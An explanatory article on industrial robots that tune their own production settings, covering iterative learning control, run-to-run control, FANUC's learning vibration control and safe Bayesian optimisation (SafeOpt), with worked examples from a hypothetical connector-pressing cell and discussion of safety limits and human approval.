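# Industrial robots that tune their own production performance: methods, safety and oversight

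## The improvement loop in a robot cell

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves a tool along three or more axes to do manufacturing work such as welding, painting, assembly or packing. Most are jointed arms. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that about 4.7 million were in operation worldwide in 2024. A robot can do little on its own, so engineers build a robot cell, which consists of one or more robots with their tools, fixtures, sensors and guards, set up for one production job.

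A robot program consists of positions, such as the point where the gripper closes on a part, and a procedure, which is the ordered list of moves, waits and signals that links them. An engineer often teaches the positions by moving the arm to each one and storing it. The arm then repeats the same motion for every part. Manufacturers historically designed industrial robots for fixed, repetitive tasks (Burn, Short and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, 2026), and a fixed program suits those tasks well.

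Traditionally, an engineer chooses the values in the program by hand. The engineer runs it slowly, raises the speed until parts start to fail or the arm starts to shake, then backs off a little, adjusts the forces in the same way and writes the values down. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes such tuning as a mixture of expertise, trial and error and rules of thumb that often takes considerable time. The engineer then keeps the same values until the product changes or too many parts are rejected.

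There is also a statistical reason to leave a stable process alone. The quality engineer W. Edwards Deming used the word "tampering" for adjusting a process in response to ordinary chance variation. Suppose each part's error is independent and random, with variance σ², and an operator corrects the machine after every part by the full amount of the last error. The next part's error is then its own random error minus the previous part's, so its variance is 2σ², twice what it would be without the corrections. Any automatic system that adjusts a cell has to avoid the same mistake.

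Some cells now contain a learner, a software component that proposes or makes changes to how the cell works based on measured results. Its settings are the numbers it may change, and its score is the measured quantity it tries to raise.

### A cell that presses connectors

In this hypothetical cell, an arm presses connectors into circuit boards while a worker loads trays nearby. All the figures are invented. The cycle time, from the start of one board to the start of the next, is 10 seconds. A learner may change the arm's approach speed (1.0 m/s at the start), its pressing force (40 N, roughly the weight of a 4 kg bag) and the width of its search pattern (1 mm). No two boards sit in exactly the same place, so the pins can miss their holes. When they do, the arm slides the connector about in the search pattern until the pins drop in.

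Each setting involves a trade-off. A faster approach shortens the cycle but leaves the arm vibrating when it arrives. More force seats a tight connector but may crack the board. A wider search finds holes that are further out of place but takes longer.

The worker with the trays could be hurt, so some terms from machine safety are needed here. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm or the closing gap between connector and board. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safety function is one that reduces a risk to people and whose failure would increase that risk, such as stopping the arm when someone reaches in. In a cell like this one, the safety functions are carried out by a safety controller, a separately designed and certified part of the control system. The learner can change the risk without adding a hazard. If it raises the approach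 speed, the moving arm is the same hazard as before, but it hits harder and gives the worker less time to step back.

### From one cycle to the next setting

The loop begins with an ordinary production cycle. The arm fetches a connector, moves it to the board, presses it in and withdraws, while sensors record the joint positions, the motor currents, the force at the wrist and the time taken. Some measurements arrive late. For example, an electrical test further down the line may reveal a bad connection only minutes afterwards. The learner computes its score from these records. If the score is the number of good boards per hour, a 10-second cycle gives 360 when every board passes and about 353 when 2% fail.

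The learner then proposes a change, and the methods differ in how they choose it. Iterative learning control corrects errors that recur in every cycle, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial, and reinforcement learning adjusts a whole rule for choosing actions by trial and error. Stenger and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation requires only that someone can set the parameters and measure the resulting performance, so an engineer can tune even a proprietary controller whose workings the vendor does not disclose. A learner can therefore improve a cell without providing any explanation of why the improvement works.

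Each proposed change should be checked before it reaches the arm. The simplest check compares the new value with the operating envelope, the approved range of settings, speeds, forces and space for the cell. A more elaborate check simulates the change. In the architecture that Burn and colleagues propose, a digital twin (a simulation model of the real cell) tests candidate motions for geometric feasibility, predicted force and compliance with safety rules. Conventional controllers then execute the motions that pass, while a separate supervisory layer monitors force and collision risk. The architecture is a conceptual framework that they have not yet validated by experiment.

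Applying the change can be as simple as writing a new number between two cycles, but some settings do not take effect immediately. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a process temperature, which may take a long time to settle after each change. If the learner scores parts made before the temperature settles, it attributes results to the new setting that are partly due to the old one.

The last step is to keep the change or undo it, and chance variation causes the most trouble here. A measured score is the true average score at that setting plus random scatter. Suppose the connector learner raises the approach speed from 1.0 to 1.05 m/s. If the arm covers 2 metres per cycle at that speed, the change saves about 0.1 seconds per cycle. Suppose also that cycle times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, because some connectors need a longer search than others. With n cycles at each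 speed, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.4 × √(2/n) seconds. For the 0.1-second gain to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, n has to be 128. The comparison takes 256 cycles, or about 43 minutes of production. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many cycles, or nearly three hours.

Restoring the earlier setting does not repair the boards the arm pressed at the bad one. Those boards have already moved down the line, where every test may miss a hairline crack.

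### Planned variation in a running plant

The loop is about as old as the robot industry. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation, the first company to produce a robot, in 1956. A year later, *Evolutionary Operation* (Box, 1957) described how a factory could improve its process through experiments run during normal production. Box, a statistician at the Dyestuffs Division of Imperial Chemical Industries in Manchester, argued that industry had too few technical specialists to improve its processes quickly, so he proposed that plant personnel run the experiments themselves. The process would then yield both the product and information about how to improve it.

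This was possible because the variations were small. A textbook chapter also titled *Evolutionary Operation* explains that an ordinary designed experiment varies the process over a reasonable range and generally disrupts production. Box's method makes changes so small that the share of defective product should not rise. However, chance variation easily hides the effects of such small changes. Detecting them takes a large amount of data, according to PharmTech, a trade publication for drug manufacturers, and the approach speed calculation shows how much.

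PharmTech also describes the usual trial plan, a simple factorial design. In the connector cell, it could pair two speeds, 0.98 and 1.02 m/s, with two forces, 39 and 41 N. The plant would rotate through the four combinations for several hundred cycles. The effect of speed is the average score of the two fast combinations minus the average of the two slow ones. The effect of force is calculated the same way after regrouping the same cycles by force, so every board contributes to both estimates. If one direction is clearly better, the plant moves its normal settings a step that way and begins again.

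Sorensen (1960), of U.S. Steel's research laboratory, wrote in *Process Improvement Through Evolutionary Operation* that laboratory and pilot-plant experiments often need to be supplemented by trials on the equipment itself. People stayed involved throughout. *Evolutionary Operations*, by Bender, Douglass and Kramer, advised plants to study only one or two variables and to summarise the results on a prominently displayed information board where anyone interested could follow them.

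Later versions needed less judgement. *EVOP Design of Experiments* (2003), a paper for automotive engineers, combined the method with the sequential simplex procedure and kept every variation within the limits that the plant's control plan already allowed. For two settings, the basic simplex compares three points, drops the worst and replaces it with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the points are 0.98 m/s with 39 N, 1.02 m/s with 39 N and 1.00 m/s with 41 N, and the first scores worst, the next trial is 1.04 m/s with 41 N. Nobody has to interpret a chart to choose that trial, so a computer can do it as easily as a foreman.

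In the same years, control engineers were taking a different approach to automating adjustment. Aircraft respond differently to their controls at different speeds and altitudes, so an autopilot with fixed parameters suits only some flight conditions. Engineers therefore worked on adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation as data come in. These controllers made adjustments in flight without any review, whereas Box's plant staff reviewed evidence before they changed a setting.

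### How far a change reaches

A learner can work on anything from a single number inside a motor controller to the shape of the product. Controller gains have the shortest reach. A gain fixes how strongly a controller reacts to an error. In the widespread PID design the command to the motor is

u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·(de/dt),

where e is the gap between where the joint should be and where it is, and the three K's are the gains. A new gain leaves the program as it was and alters how tightly the arm follows it.

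Changes to the robot's motion path and speed affect the space around it. An arm that cuts a corner to save time passes through places it didn't before, and the worker with the trays may be used to resting a hand in one of them.

Process settings, such as force or heat, affect the part itself. *Manufacturing Process Parameter Optimization* (Paranjape, Peterek and Schmitt, 2026) separates parameters that a plant can adjust, such as the roller gap in a rolling mill, from those it cannot, such as ambient temperature or material properties. The learner controls only the adjustable parameters, but their best values depend on the others. A force of 40 N may suit one supplier's connectors but be too much for the next batch. Insertion force is clearly a process setting, while search width is also partly a motion setting.

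A learner may also replace the policy itself, a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Stenger and colleagues say that controller tuning usually involves fewer than ten parameters, each of which an engineer can interpret, while a neural network has thousands or millions. Nobody can read a million altered weights and object to them the way an engineer can object to a force setting of 42 N, and the effect of the change may appear only when a board arrives at an unusual angle.

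A faster cell affects the schedule of the whole line. If the connector learner cuts the cycle from 10 seconds to 9, the cell presses 400 boards an hour instead of 360. The worker must then load trays 11% faster, and if the next station still needs 10 seconds per board, boards will queue in front of it. Changes to the product's design reach furthest. If the learner's records show that most failed insertions involve one blunt-edged connector, it might suggest a tapered one, and that decision involves drawings, suppliers and any approval the product holds.

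The reach of a change indicates how many people and machines outside the cell it affects, and so who should be told beforehand. Reach is not a measure of danger, since a new schedule may only annoy people, while a badly chosen gain can set an arm swinging.

Published experiments cluster at the short end. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware. They counted 26 studies on laboratory demonstrators such as inverted pendulums, 28 on walking and other locomotion, 17 on robot manipulation and 11 on industrial and process control. The manipulation group includes screw insertion and force-controlled assembly, which are similar to the connector job. The industrial group also includes work on particle accelerators, so it contains less industrial work than its label suggests. The count covers only Bayesian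 optimisation and excludes companies' unpublished work.

### When the learning happens

A learner can do all of its learning before deployment. Engineers train or tune it in simulation, on recorded data, or on the real arm during commissioning, and then put a frozen model into production, one that does not change during use. In the tutorial example by Stenger and colleagues, the search stops and the controller then runs with the best parameters found.

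Learning in batches adds further rounds of training after the first. The cell collects data for some weeks while its model stays frozen. Engineers then retrain the model elsewhere, test the new version and release it to the cell. Between releases, the cell runs a version that someone has examined.

Learning during production allows no such pause. The connector cell completes 8,640 cycles a day when it runs around the clock. If its learner revised a setting after every 256 cycles, the comparison length worked out above, it would make more than 30 decisions a day, many of them at night. But it can adjust to drift in the process, such as from gripper wear or a new batch of boards, without waiting for the next release. It also has to keep exploring, which means trying settings whose results are not yet known on boards the factory intends to sell.

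The word "online" has two meanings here. Paranjape and colleagues use it for adjusting process parameters during production as conditions change, in contrast to offline optimisation, which fixes them beforehand. Stenger and colleagues use it for tuning on real hardware, whether or not the hardware is producing anything for sale. In either sense, an online system may or may not be changing its learned model. For example, a frozen network could use camera images of each board to choose a different insertion force every 10 seconds. It would be online in the first sense even though it has learned nothing since its release. Anyone testing the cell needs to know whether the rule for choosing the force has changed.

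Adjustment during production remains uncommon in research. Paranjape and colleagues collected about 220 papers from two decades and found that online optimisation made up only 6–7% of the work. One example is a system by Guo and colleagues (2019) that used reinforcement learning to adjust the injection moulding of optical lenses in real time. They found no online studies of metal forming methods such as rolling and forging. Paranjape and colleagues attribute the reluctance to train on live processes to the risk of stopping production and wasting material. Researchers usually train the algorithm on a simulation or a statistical model built from earlier data instead, so the settings it finds are only as good as that model.

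### Advice and action

An advisory learner displays its proposed value, say 42 N instead of 40 N, and an engineer decides whether to enter it. Other learners write the new value into the controller directly. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, the connector learner might be allowed to change the force by up to 1 N without approval but need approval for larger changes.

This question is separate from when the system learns. An advisory learner can update its model after every board but still need a signature before anything changes, while a frozen policy acts on every board months after its learning ended. Box's scheme was advisory because staff reviewed the accumulated results before they changed the process. That review took little effort when a plant was varying one or two factors and posting the averages on a noticeboard. When a decision is due every 43 minutes, day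 and night, an engineer who approves each one is either doing little else or approving them without review.

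## Correcting errors that repeat from cycle to cycle

A machine that repeats one motion tends to make the same errors every time. Oomen (2020), in *Learning for Advanced Motion Control*, measured this on a desktop printer, whose carriage repeats one motion, as the connector arm does. He recorded the carriage's position error during ten identical strokes, averaged the ten records at each instant, and subtracted the average from each record. The remaining error, which differed from stroke to stroke, was typically less than a tenth the size of the repeating error. An ordinary feedback controller does not remove the repeating error because it responds only once an error exists, so it is late at the same point in every stroke.

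Iterative learning control uses the record of one cycle to correct the next one in advance. *A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control* (Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne, 2006) finds the basic idea in a US patent filed in 1967 and a Japanese paper from 1978, but traces the wide interest in it to several articles from 1984. That year, *Bettering operation of dynamic systems by learning* (Arimoto, Kawamura and Miyazaki, 1984) proposed a "betterment process" for machines such as robots. It assumed that the machine can run repeatedly, cheaply and quickly, starting from the same physical conditions each time. A robot roughly meets that assumption if it returns to its home position and comes to rest before starting each part.

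### The update and its convergence condition

The robot divides its cycle into short instants, perhaps a thousand per second, and stores the error at each one. Before the next cycle it calculates a new set of corrections:

u(k+1) = Q[u(k) + L e(k)]

Here k is the cycle number. The signal u(k) holds the corrections, one for each instant, that the robot adds to its ordinary commands during that cycle, and e(k) holds the errors it recorded. L, the learning gain, sets how much correction to add for each millimetre of error. Q is a filter that can weaken the correction before the robot uses it, and Q = 1 leaves it unchanged. Because the robot has the whole record before the next cycle starts, it can act before an error appears. If a joint responds 5 milliseconds after a command, L can move the correction 5 milliseconds earlier.

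The convergence condition is easiest to derive when every quantity is a single number. Let P be the machine's response, meaning how far the tool moves for each millimetre of correction, and let d be the error with no correction at all. Then e(k) = d − P u(k), and with Q = 1 the next error is

e(k+1) = d − P[u(k) + L e(k)] = (1 − LP) e(k).

Each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − LP. The error shrinks toward zero if |1 − LP| is less than 1, so LP must be between 0 and 2.

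Suppose the connector arm always arrives 1 mm to one side, with L = 0.5 and P = 1. The factor is 0.5, so the error falls to 0.5 mm, then 0.25 mm, and drops below 0.01 mm after seven cycles. If an engineer then fits a more flexible tool that swings, so that P = 5, the factor becomes −1.5, and a 1 mm error grows to 1.5 mm on the other side, then 2.25 mm on the first side. A smaller gain tolerates more change in P but corrects the error more slowly. With L = 0.1, the error would converge for any P between 0 and 20, but with the original tool it would take 22 cycles to fall by 90%.

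A real arm's response depends on frequency and is often largest near the frequencies at which the arm naturally vibrates. In Oomen's first trial of learning on the printer, his model of the carriage left out the flexibility of the rubber drive belt. The error fell for three strokes, then grew from the fourth onwards. Suppose, for example, that an error consists of 1 mm of slow deviation, which halves each cycle, and 0.01 mm of vibration, which grows by 50% each cycle. The total falls for five cycles, to about 0.11 mm, but by the twelfth it is 1.3 mm and nearly all vibration. Bristow and colleagues advise engineers to keep watching for high-frequency growth for several cycles after the error seems to have settled.

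They also give a simulated example that converges but would wreck a machine before it did. Its gain is 0.5 and its immediate response is 1, as in the connector arm with its first tool, so the factor at each instant is 0.5. The error still grows by nine orders of magnitude over the first 12 cycles before falling to zero. This happens because the simulated machine keeps moving long after each correction, so a correction at one instant disturbs the motion at all later instants. The error at the first instant halves every cycle because nothing comes before it, but later errors can settle only after the earlier ones have, and they grow in the meantime. Designers therefore prefer a stricter condition, |Q(1 − LP)| < 1 at every frequency, which makes the error move closer to its final value in every cycle. The simulated machine fails this condition because its response to a steady signal is 100,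 which gives a factor of 49.

### What the filter gives up

With the filter included, the same derivation gives

e(k+1) = Q(1 − LP) e(k) + (1 − Q) d,

and the error settles at (1 − Q) d / [1 − Q(1 − LP)]. It reaches zero only if Q = 1.

Setting Q = 0.6 in the connector cell shrinks the factor for the flexible tool from 1.5 to 0.9 in size, so the error now converges slowly, from the original 1 mm to 0.21 mm. With the original tool, the same setting leaves an error of 0.57 mm, which Q = 1 would have removed completely. The cell has this error even on days when nobody changes the tool.

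Engineers reduce the remaining error by making Q depend on frequency. They keep it near 1 for slow errors and lower it for fast vibration, where they know the machine's response less well. Oomen added the belt's flexibility to his model and then applied a filter of this kind. The printer's error fell with every stroke and came close to the position sensor's resolution within ten strokes.

The filter does not help when the task changes. On a larger flatbed printer, Oomen ran several tasks along a square path and then switched to a triangle. Learning had greatly reduced the error on the square, but on the triangle it did worse than feedback alone, because the stored corrections were for specific instants on the old path. A version that learns physical parameters instead worked well on both shapes. For example, the force needed to accelerate a carriage is its mass times the acceleration, and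 the mass is the same on any path. In *An ILC approach to feed-forward friction compensation*, Norrlöf and Gunnarsson apply a similar idea to industrial robots by learning a model of joint friction from operating data, though they support it only with simulations.

When learning runs on several axes at once, correcting one axis can also disturb the others. The error diverged when Oomen's group applied the single-axis method separately to each axis of the flatbed printer, but converged when they used a design that accounted for the interaction between the axes.

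### Adjusting the next batch

Semiconductor plants apply the same principle to whole production runs. They cannot measure a wafer's quality while a tool is processing it, so any correction has to wait for a later run. *The stability and performance of the EWMA and double-EWMA run-to-run controllers* calls this scheme, run-to-run control, the cornerstone of process control in the industry. EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older results progressively less weight.

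Wang and He, chemical engineers at Auburn and Tuskegee Universities, give the usual form of the controller. It assumes that the result y equals an offset a plus a known rate b times the setting u. After each run it updates the offset and chooses the next setting to hit the target T:

new a = ω(y − bu) + (1 − ω)(old a), next u = (T − new a)/b.

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a tool deposits film at 2 nanometres per second, the target is 100 nm and the current offset estimate is 10 nm. The tool therefore runs for 45 seconds. The film comes out at 104 nm, which implies an offset of 14 nm. With ω = 0.3, the controller raises its estimate to 11.2 nm and runs the next wafer for 44.4 seconds. A full correction would have cut the time to 43 seconds. If the true deposition rate is β, each run multiplies a constant error by 1 − ωβ/b. This is the factor 1 − LP again, with L = ω/b and P =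 β.

The partial correction protects against over-adjustment, which Deming called tampering. For a stable process with random variance σ² and a correctly known rate, the controller raises the variance of the results to 2σ²/(2 − ω). Full correction (ω = 1) doubles it, while ω = 0.3 adds 18% and ω = 0.1 adds 5%. However, a smaller weight makes the controller respond more slowly to real changes. After a sudden shift, it removes 90% of the error in seven runs with ω = 0.3 but needs 22 with ω = 0.1. The choice of weight therefore depends on how often the process really moves. Some plants also leave the setting alone until a result falls outside a fixed limit.

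Late measurements make over-adjustment worse, because the controller keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. One extra run of delay lowers the upper limit on LP from 2 to 1. If the connector cell took its score from an electrical test five minutes later on the production line, each result would be 30 cycles old and LP would have to stay below about 0.05.

Iterative learning corrects errors that repeat from cycle to cycle, so it suits the connector arm's approach, which has a large repeating error. Each board's offset is mostly random, so a learner that shifted the arm by the last board's offset would make the next insertion worse. To reduce the effect of random variation, Bristow and colleagues suggest running several cycles between updates and learning from their average.

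### Learned vibration suppression on commercial robots

The Japanese robot maker FANUC sells a function called Learning Vibration Control, mainly for spot welding and handling heavy parts. An engineer attaches an accelerometer to the tool and runs the taught path several times. The robot learns corrections that suppress vibration, so it can move faster. The engineer then removes the sensor.

The FANUC patent *Robot and spot welding robot with learning control function* (Inaba and Ichinose, 2014) describes such a procedure in detail, with the same L and Q and the same condition for the error to shrink every time. The robot starts at, for example, 10% of the speed taught in its program and updates its corrections until the remaining vibration falls below a set level. It then repeats this at 20%, and so on up to a maximum speed. The controller calculates that maximum from the speed and acceleration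 that the arm can tolerate and the desired life of its gear reducers. The torque for acceleration rises with the square of speed, so a motion 10% faster needs about 21% more of it.

In a later FANUC patent application, *Robot For Controlling Learning In View Of Operation In Production Line*, Washizu, Suzuki and Wang (2018) point out that vibration during the learning runs can damage the part, while learning without a part means stopping the line. Their design lets the user set vibration limits for different stretches of the path, loose while the arm carries a part and strict while it puts the part down. The controller changes speed only within those limits.

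The published gains are the maker's own figures. The FANUC brochure *LVC suppresses vibration on heavy workpieces* claims cycle times 10 to 15% faster, and FANUC America (2016) claimed a cut of up to 15% in motion cycle time. If the connector arm spent 4 of its 10 seconds moving, a 15% cut in motion time would shorten the whole cycle by only 6%. Another FANUC brochure, *Learning Robot* (2022), reports that the cycle on a car-body welding line with 30 robots fell from 45.1 to 39.6 seconds. It gives the reduction as 10.2%, but those times give 12.2%. A related function that FANUC (2019) introduced for laser cutting and similar work uses an accelerometer to correct the shape of the path.

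Independent researchers have tested the underlying method on other robots, and their results concern accuracy more than speed. Norrlöf and Gunnarsson compared several versions on a commercial ABB robot and found that those using more knowledge of the robot performed better (*Experimental comparison of some classical iterative learning control algorithms*, 2002). Cano Marchal, Sörnmo and colleagues reported up to 85% smaller position errors in a milling experiment (*Iterative Learning Control for Machining with Industrial Robots*, 2014). Kostić, Matijević and colleagues extended the method to a gripper flexibly connected to an industrial transfer mechanism, where the gripper's tip does not simply follow the motor (*Implementation of iterative learning control in a walking beam motion system*, 2025).

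### What an engineer can prove, and for how long

Iterative learning control is probably the easiest kind of self-tuning to assure. The designer chooses only L and Q. The stored corrections are far more numerous, but an engineer can plot them along a known path and cap their size. Most importantly, the engineer can test the convergence condition before any learning starts by checking it directly against measurements of the machine's response across frequencies, which Oomen describes as fast, accurate and inexpensive to make. The convergence proof covers only tracking error, and a faster motion has a longer stopping distance even if it converges perfectly.

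The proof also holds only for the responses the engineer measured. An arm's response changes even within one program. Tajima, Miyashita and Yoshioka (2026) note in *Velocity Profile Generation for Industrial Robots Considering Natural Frequency Variations* that a robot's natural frequency varies with its posture, which makes vibration hard to suppress. Inaba and Ichinose therefore measure the response in several postures and require the condition to hold in all of them. A new tool, a heavier part or a worn gearbox can still push the arm's response outside the measured range.

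Some of these changes are easy to detect. In the FANUC patent, if an engineer moves a taught point by more than a set distance, the robot returns to the original taught speed for the move to that point. Wear is harder to detect because nobody enters it into the controller.

FANUC stops the learning once the error is small, which rules out runaway growth, but the stored correction can still become wrong. Suppose the connector arm has learned a 1 mm correction with P = 1 and now has the flexible tool with P = 5. The same correction moves the tool 5 mm, so the arm misses by 4 mm in every cycle, four times as far as before it learned. An error that large would be obvious, but a small increase in vibration might not be. According to Inaba and Ichinose, the motor's position sensor cannot measure the tool's vibration directly. The accelerometer is no longer on the arm, so someone has to refit it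 from time to time and repeat the measurement.

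## Searching for better settings with a statistical model

Iterative learning control records the error at every instant of the cycle, so it can calculate which way to correct the motion. A score such as good boards per hour does not provide that direction. If the connector cell produces 353 good boards in an hour instead of 360, the approach may have been too fast or the pressing force too low, and the learner has to try other settings and compare the results to find out.

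Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings to choose which settings to try. Stenger and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kushner in 1964, and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait. The method often needs only tens of trials, while deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions. It needs far fewer because the engineer keeps a conventional controller and leaves only a few settings to tune.

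### From a few trials to a prediction

The learner begins with a handful of trials spread over the permitted range. Stenger and colleagues recommend about four more than the number of settings, which would be seven for the connector cell's three. It then fits a model, nearly always a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The model treats the unknown true scores at all possible settings as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel states how strongly the scores at two settings are correlated. In a common choice, the correlation between speeds x and x′ is

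ρ = exp[−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²],

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose that before any trial the model predicts m = 350 good boards per hour at every speed, with a standard deviation of s = 10. The learner runs a trial at 1.00 m/s and measures y = 360, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 5. The prediction at another speed then has

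mean μ = m + ρw(y − m) and variance σ² = s²(1 − ρ²w),

where w = s²/(s² + 5²) = 0.8 is the weight that the model gives to the measurement. With more trials the same calculation uses matrices.

To choose the next trial, the learner needs a rule that weighs the predicted score against the uncertainty. One of the simplest is the upper confidence bound, which picks the setting with the largest value of

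μ(x) + κσ(x).

The multiplier κ sets how much the learner values uncertainty. With a length scale of 0.1 m/s, three candidate speeds compare as follows.

| Speed (m/s) | Correlation ρ | Predicted score μ | Standard deviation σ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 358.0 | 4.5 | 362.5 | 366.9 |
| 1.05 | 0.88 | 357.1 | 6.1 | 363.2 | 369.3 |
| 1.20 | 0.14 | 351.1 | 9.9 | 361.0 | 370.9 |

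With κ = 1, the learner next tries 1.05 m/s, which is close to speeds it has already tested. With κ = 2, it instead tries 1.20 m/s, where the predicted score is the lowest of the three but the prediction is the most uncertain. After each trial, it refits the model and chooses again, until it reaches its trial limit or the score stops improving.

Because the results depend so much on κ, Stenger and colleagues advise beginners to use more elaborate rules that don't use it, though they find that comparisons of the rules on real tuning tasks are inconclusive. They also advise that the learner keep the tried setting with the best predicted score rather than the one with the best measured score. A single measurement may be high by luck, whereas the prediction also draws on neighbouring trials.

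The model usually assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed. Under that assumption extreme values are almost impossible, so one jammed connector can distort the predictions over a whole range of speeds. The trials also take time. If each one averaged 128 cycles, as in the earlier comparison of approach speeds, 30 trials would take nearly 11 hours of production. A plant that sells the boards loses money on every poor trial, so it should judge a method by the total loss over all trials as well as by the setting it finds.

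### SafeOpt and the 60 N limit

The upper confidence bound does not rule out trials that would crack the board. A designer can add constraints in two ways. Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final setting to meet them. It allows violations during the search, which may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a scrapped test piece. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to meet them.

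Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known safe method, SafeOpt, in 2015. It set a single limit, on the score itself. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several constraints on other measured quantities. The learner fits one model to the score and one to each constrained quantity. It needs at least one starting setting that engineers know to be safe, and it tries another setting only if the pessimistic prediction for every constrained quantity is within its limit.

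Suppose the peak force on a board must stay below 60 N. Peak force can exceed the 40 N pressing force because the arm is still moving when the connector touches the board. For an approach speed of 1.05 m/s, the model predicts a peak of 52 N with a standard deviation of 3 N. With a multiplier of 2, the pessimistic prediction is 52 + 2 × 3 = 58 N, so SafeOpt allows the setting. For 1.10 m/s, the model predicts 56 N with a standard deviation of 4 N. The pessimistic prediction is then 56 + 2 × 4 = 64 N, so SafeOpt rejects the setting even though 56 N is below the limit.

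SafeOpt may later admit a setting it has refused. If trials at 1.05 and 1.07 m/s leave the predicted force for 1.10 m/s at 56 N but cut its standard deviation to 1.5 N, the pessimistic value falls to 59 N and SafeOpt admits that speed. SafeOpt therefore considers two groups of admitted settings for its next trial. The first contains settings that could still be the best, because their optimistic score is at least as high as the best pessimistic score so far. The second contains settings near the edge of the admitted region, where a favourable result would admit new settings. From both groups together, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic predictions, for the score or for any constraint.

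SafeOpt cannot cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. Suppose peak force exceeds 60 N between 1.10 and 1.20 m/s, because the arm vibrates at those speeds, and drops again above 1.20 m/s. If SafeOpt starts below 1.10 m/s, it stays there, however good the faster settings are. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove only that it comes close to the best setting it can safely reach from its starting point.

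Their safety guarantee also applies to the true average at each setting, not to individual presses, which scatter around that average. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 4 N, about 31% of presses would exceed the 60 N limit at a setting with a true average of 58 N. To protect each board, the learner has to add the scatter to the model's uncertainty. At 1.05 m/s the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 N, so the pessimistic prediction becomes 62 N and the setting that SafeOpt admitted fails.

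### Trials on machines

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a small commercial four-rotor drone, tuning two gains of its position controller. In each trial, they had the drone move one metre and scored its performance over the next five seconds. They deliberately included gains in the search range that were certain to make it crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly, and the constraint ruled out gains that performed significantly worse. With a multiplier of 2, the learner first stayed close to the starting gains, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the best region. None of its 30 trials violated the constraint. In a second experiment with a different controller, a search without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting, while the safe search did not.

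Thirty trials without a violation are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If trials were independent, a method that broke the limit in 9% of them would still have about a 6% chance of completing all 30 without breaking it.

A later experiment used equipment closer to that found in factories. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned four gains on one axis of an industrial-grade positioning stage. The score was the average position error just after a move, and the constraints limited that error and the high-frequency vibration in the velocity. They compared the manufacturer's automatic tuner with three safe learning methods, all using a multiplier of 3. The original SafeOpt evaluates every point on a grid of settings. Their own version replaces the grid with a numerical search, and the third, GoOSE, spends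 less effort on widening the safe region. They then measured the error at ten positions on the stage.

| Method | Average position error (scaled) | Tuning time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's tuner | 52.6 | 2 |
| SafeOpt with a grid | 136.7 | 253 (stopped early) |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 23.3 | 37 |
| GoOSE | 31.7 | 18 |

SafeOpt without a grid cut the error by 56% compared with the manufacturer's tuner, and the stage settled in about 120 milliseconds instead of 160. On a machine that makes thousands of moves a day, the faster settling could quickly make up for the 35 extra minutes of tuning. But the manufacturer's tuner left one of the four gains at zero, so some of the improvement may come simply from using that gain. The paper doesn't report how many trials broke a constraint, so its evidence for better tuning is stronger than its evidence for safety.

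Computation took up most of the 37 minutes. The learner ran 100 trials at about 22 seconds each, of which the measurement took only 1.2 seconds. The grid version slowed until choosing a single trial took 20 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after 50 trials.

Such industrial trials are rare. Stenger and colleagues counted 11, three of which involve particle accelerators or similar research machines. The other eight cover a throttle valve, a computer-controlled machine tool, metal 3D printing, two precision motion systems, an electric motor, a current and voltage controller and a waste crane. Three of the eight date from 2025: the 3D printing, the motor and one of the motion systems, which serves the semiconductor industry. The motor and motion studies used safe exploration.

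There is even less evidence for robot arms. Of the 16 studies with safe exploration that the review lists, only one, on a soft gripper, is among its robot manipulation studies. The screw insertion study used a method that allows for failed trials and learns to avoid the settings where they occur. Stenger and colleagues conclude that the methods have advanced further than their use outside laboratory demonstrators.

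### What the guarantee rests on

With a multiplier of 2, a setting whose pessimistic prediction lies exactly at the limit has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding that limit in one trial, if the model is right. Over 100 independent trials of such settings, the chance of at least one violation would be about 90%. Real searches spend only some of their trials at the edge, but Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk per trial and does not limit the risk over the whole search.

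Their proof uses a multiplier that covers all trials together:

κ = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ describes the measurement noise, δ is the accepted probability of any violation during the whole search, and γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided about the unknown functions. B is an assumed upper bound on how irregular those functions are, as measured by the chosen kernel's norm (the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm). This norm is small for a gentle curve and large for one that changes more abruptly than expected under the kernel.

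For the connector cell, suppose B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, with forces rescaled so that the model's initial standard deviation is 1. The multiplier is then 3.3, and the pessimistic prediction for 1.05 m/s rises from 58 N to about 62 N, so SafeOpt would reject the setting. If B were 10, the multiplier would be 11.3, and SafeOpt would reject nearly every setting it had not already tried. SafeOpt's decisions therefore depend heavily on B, which no sensor measures.

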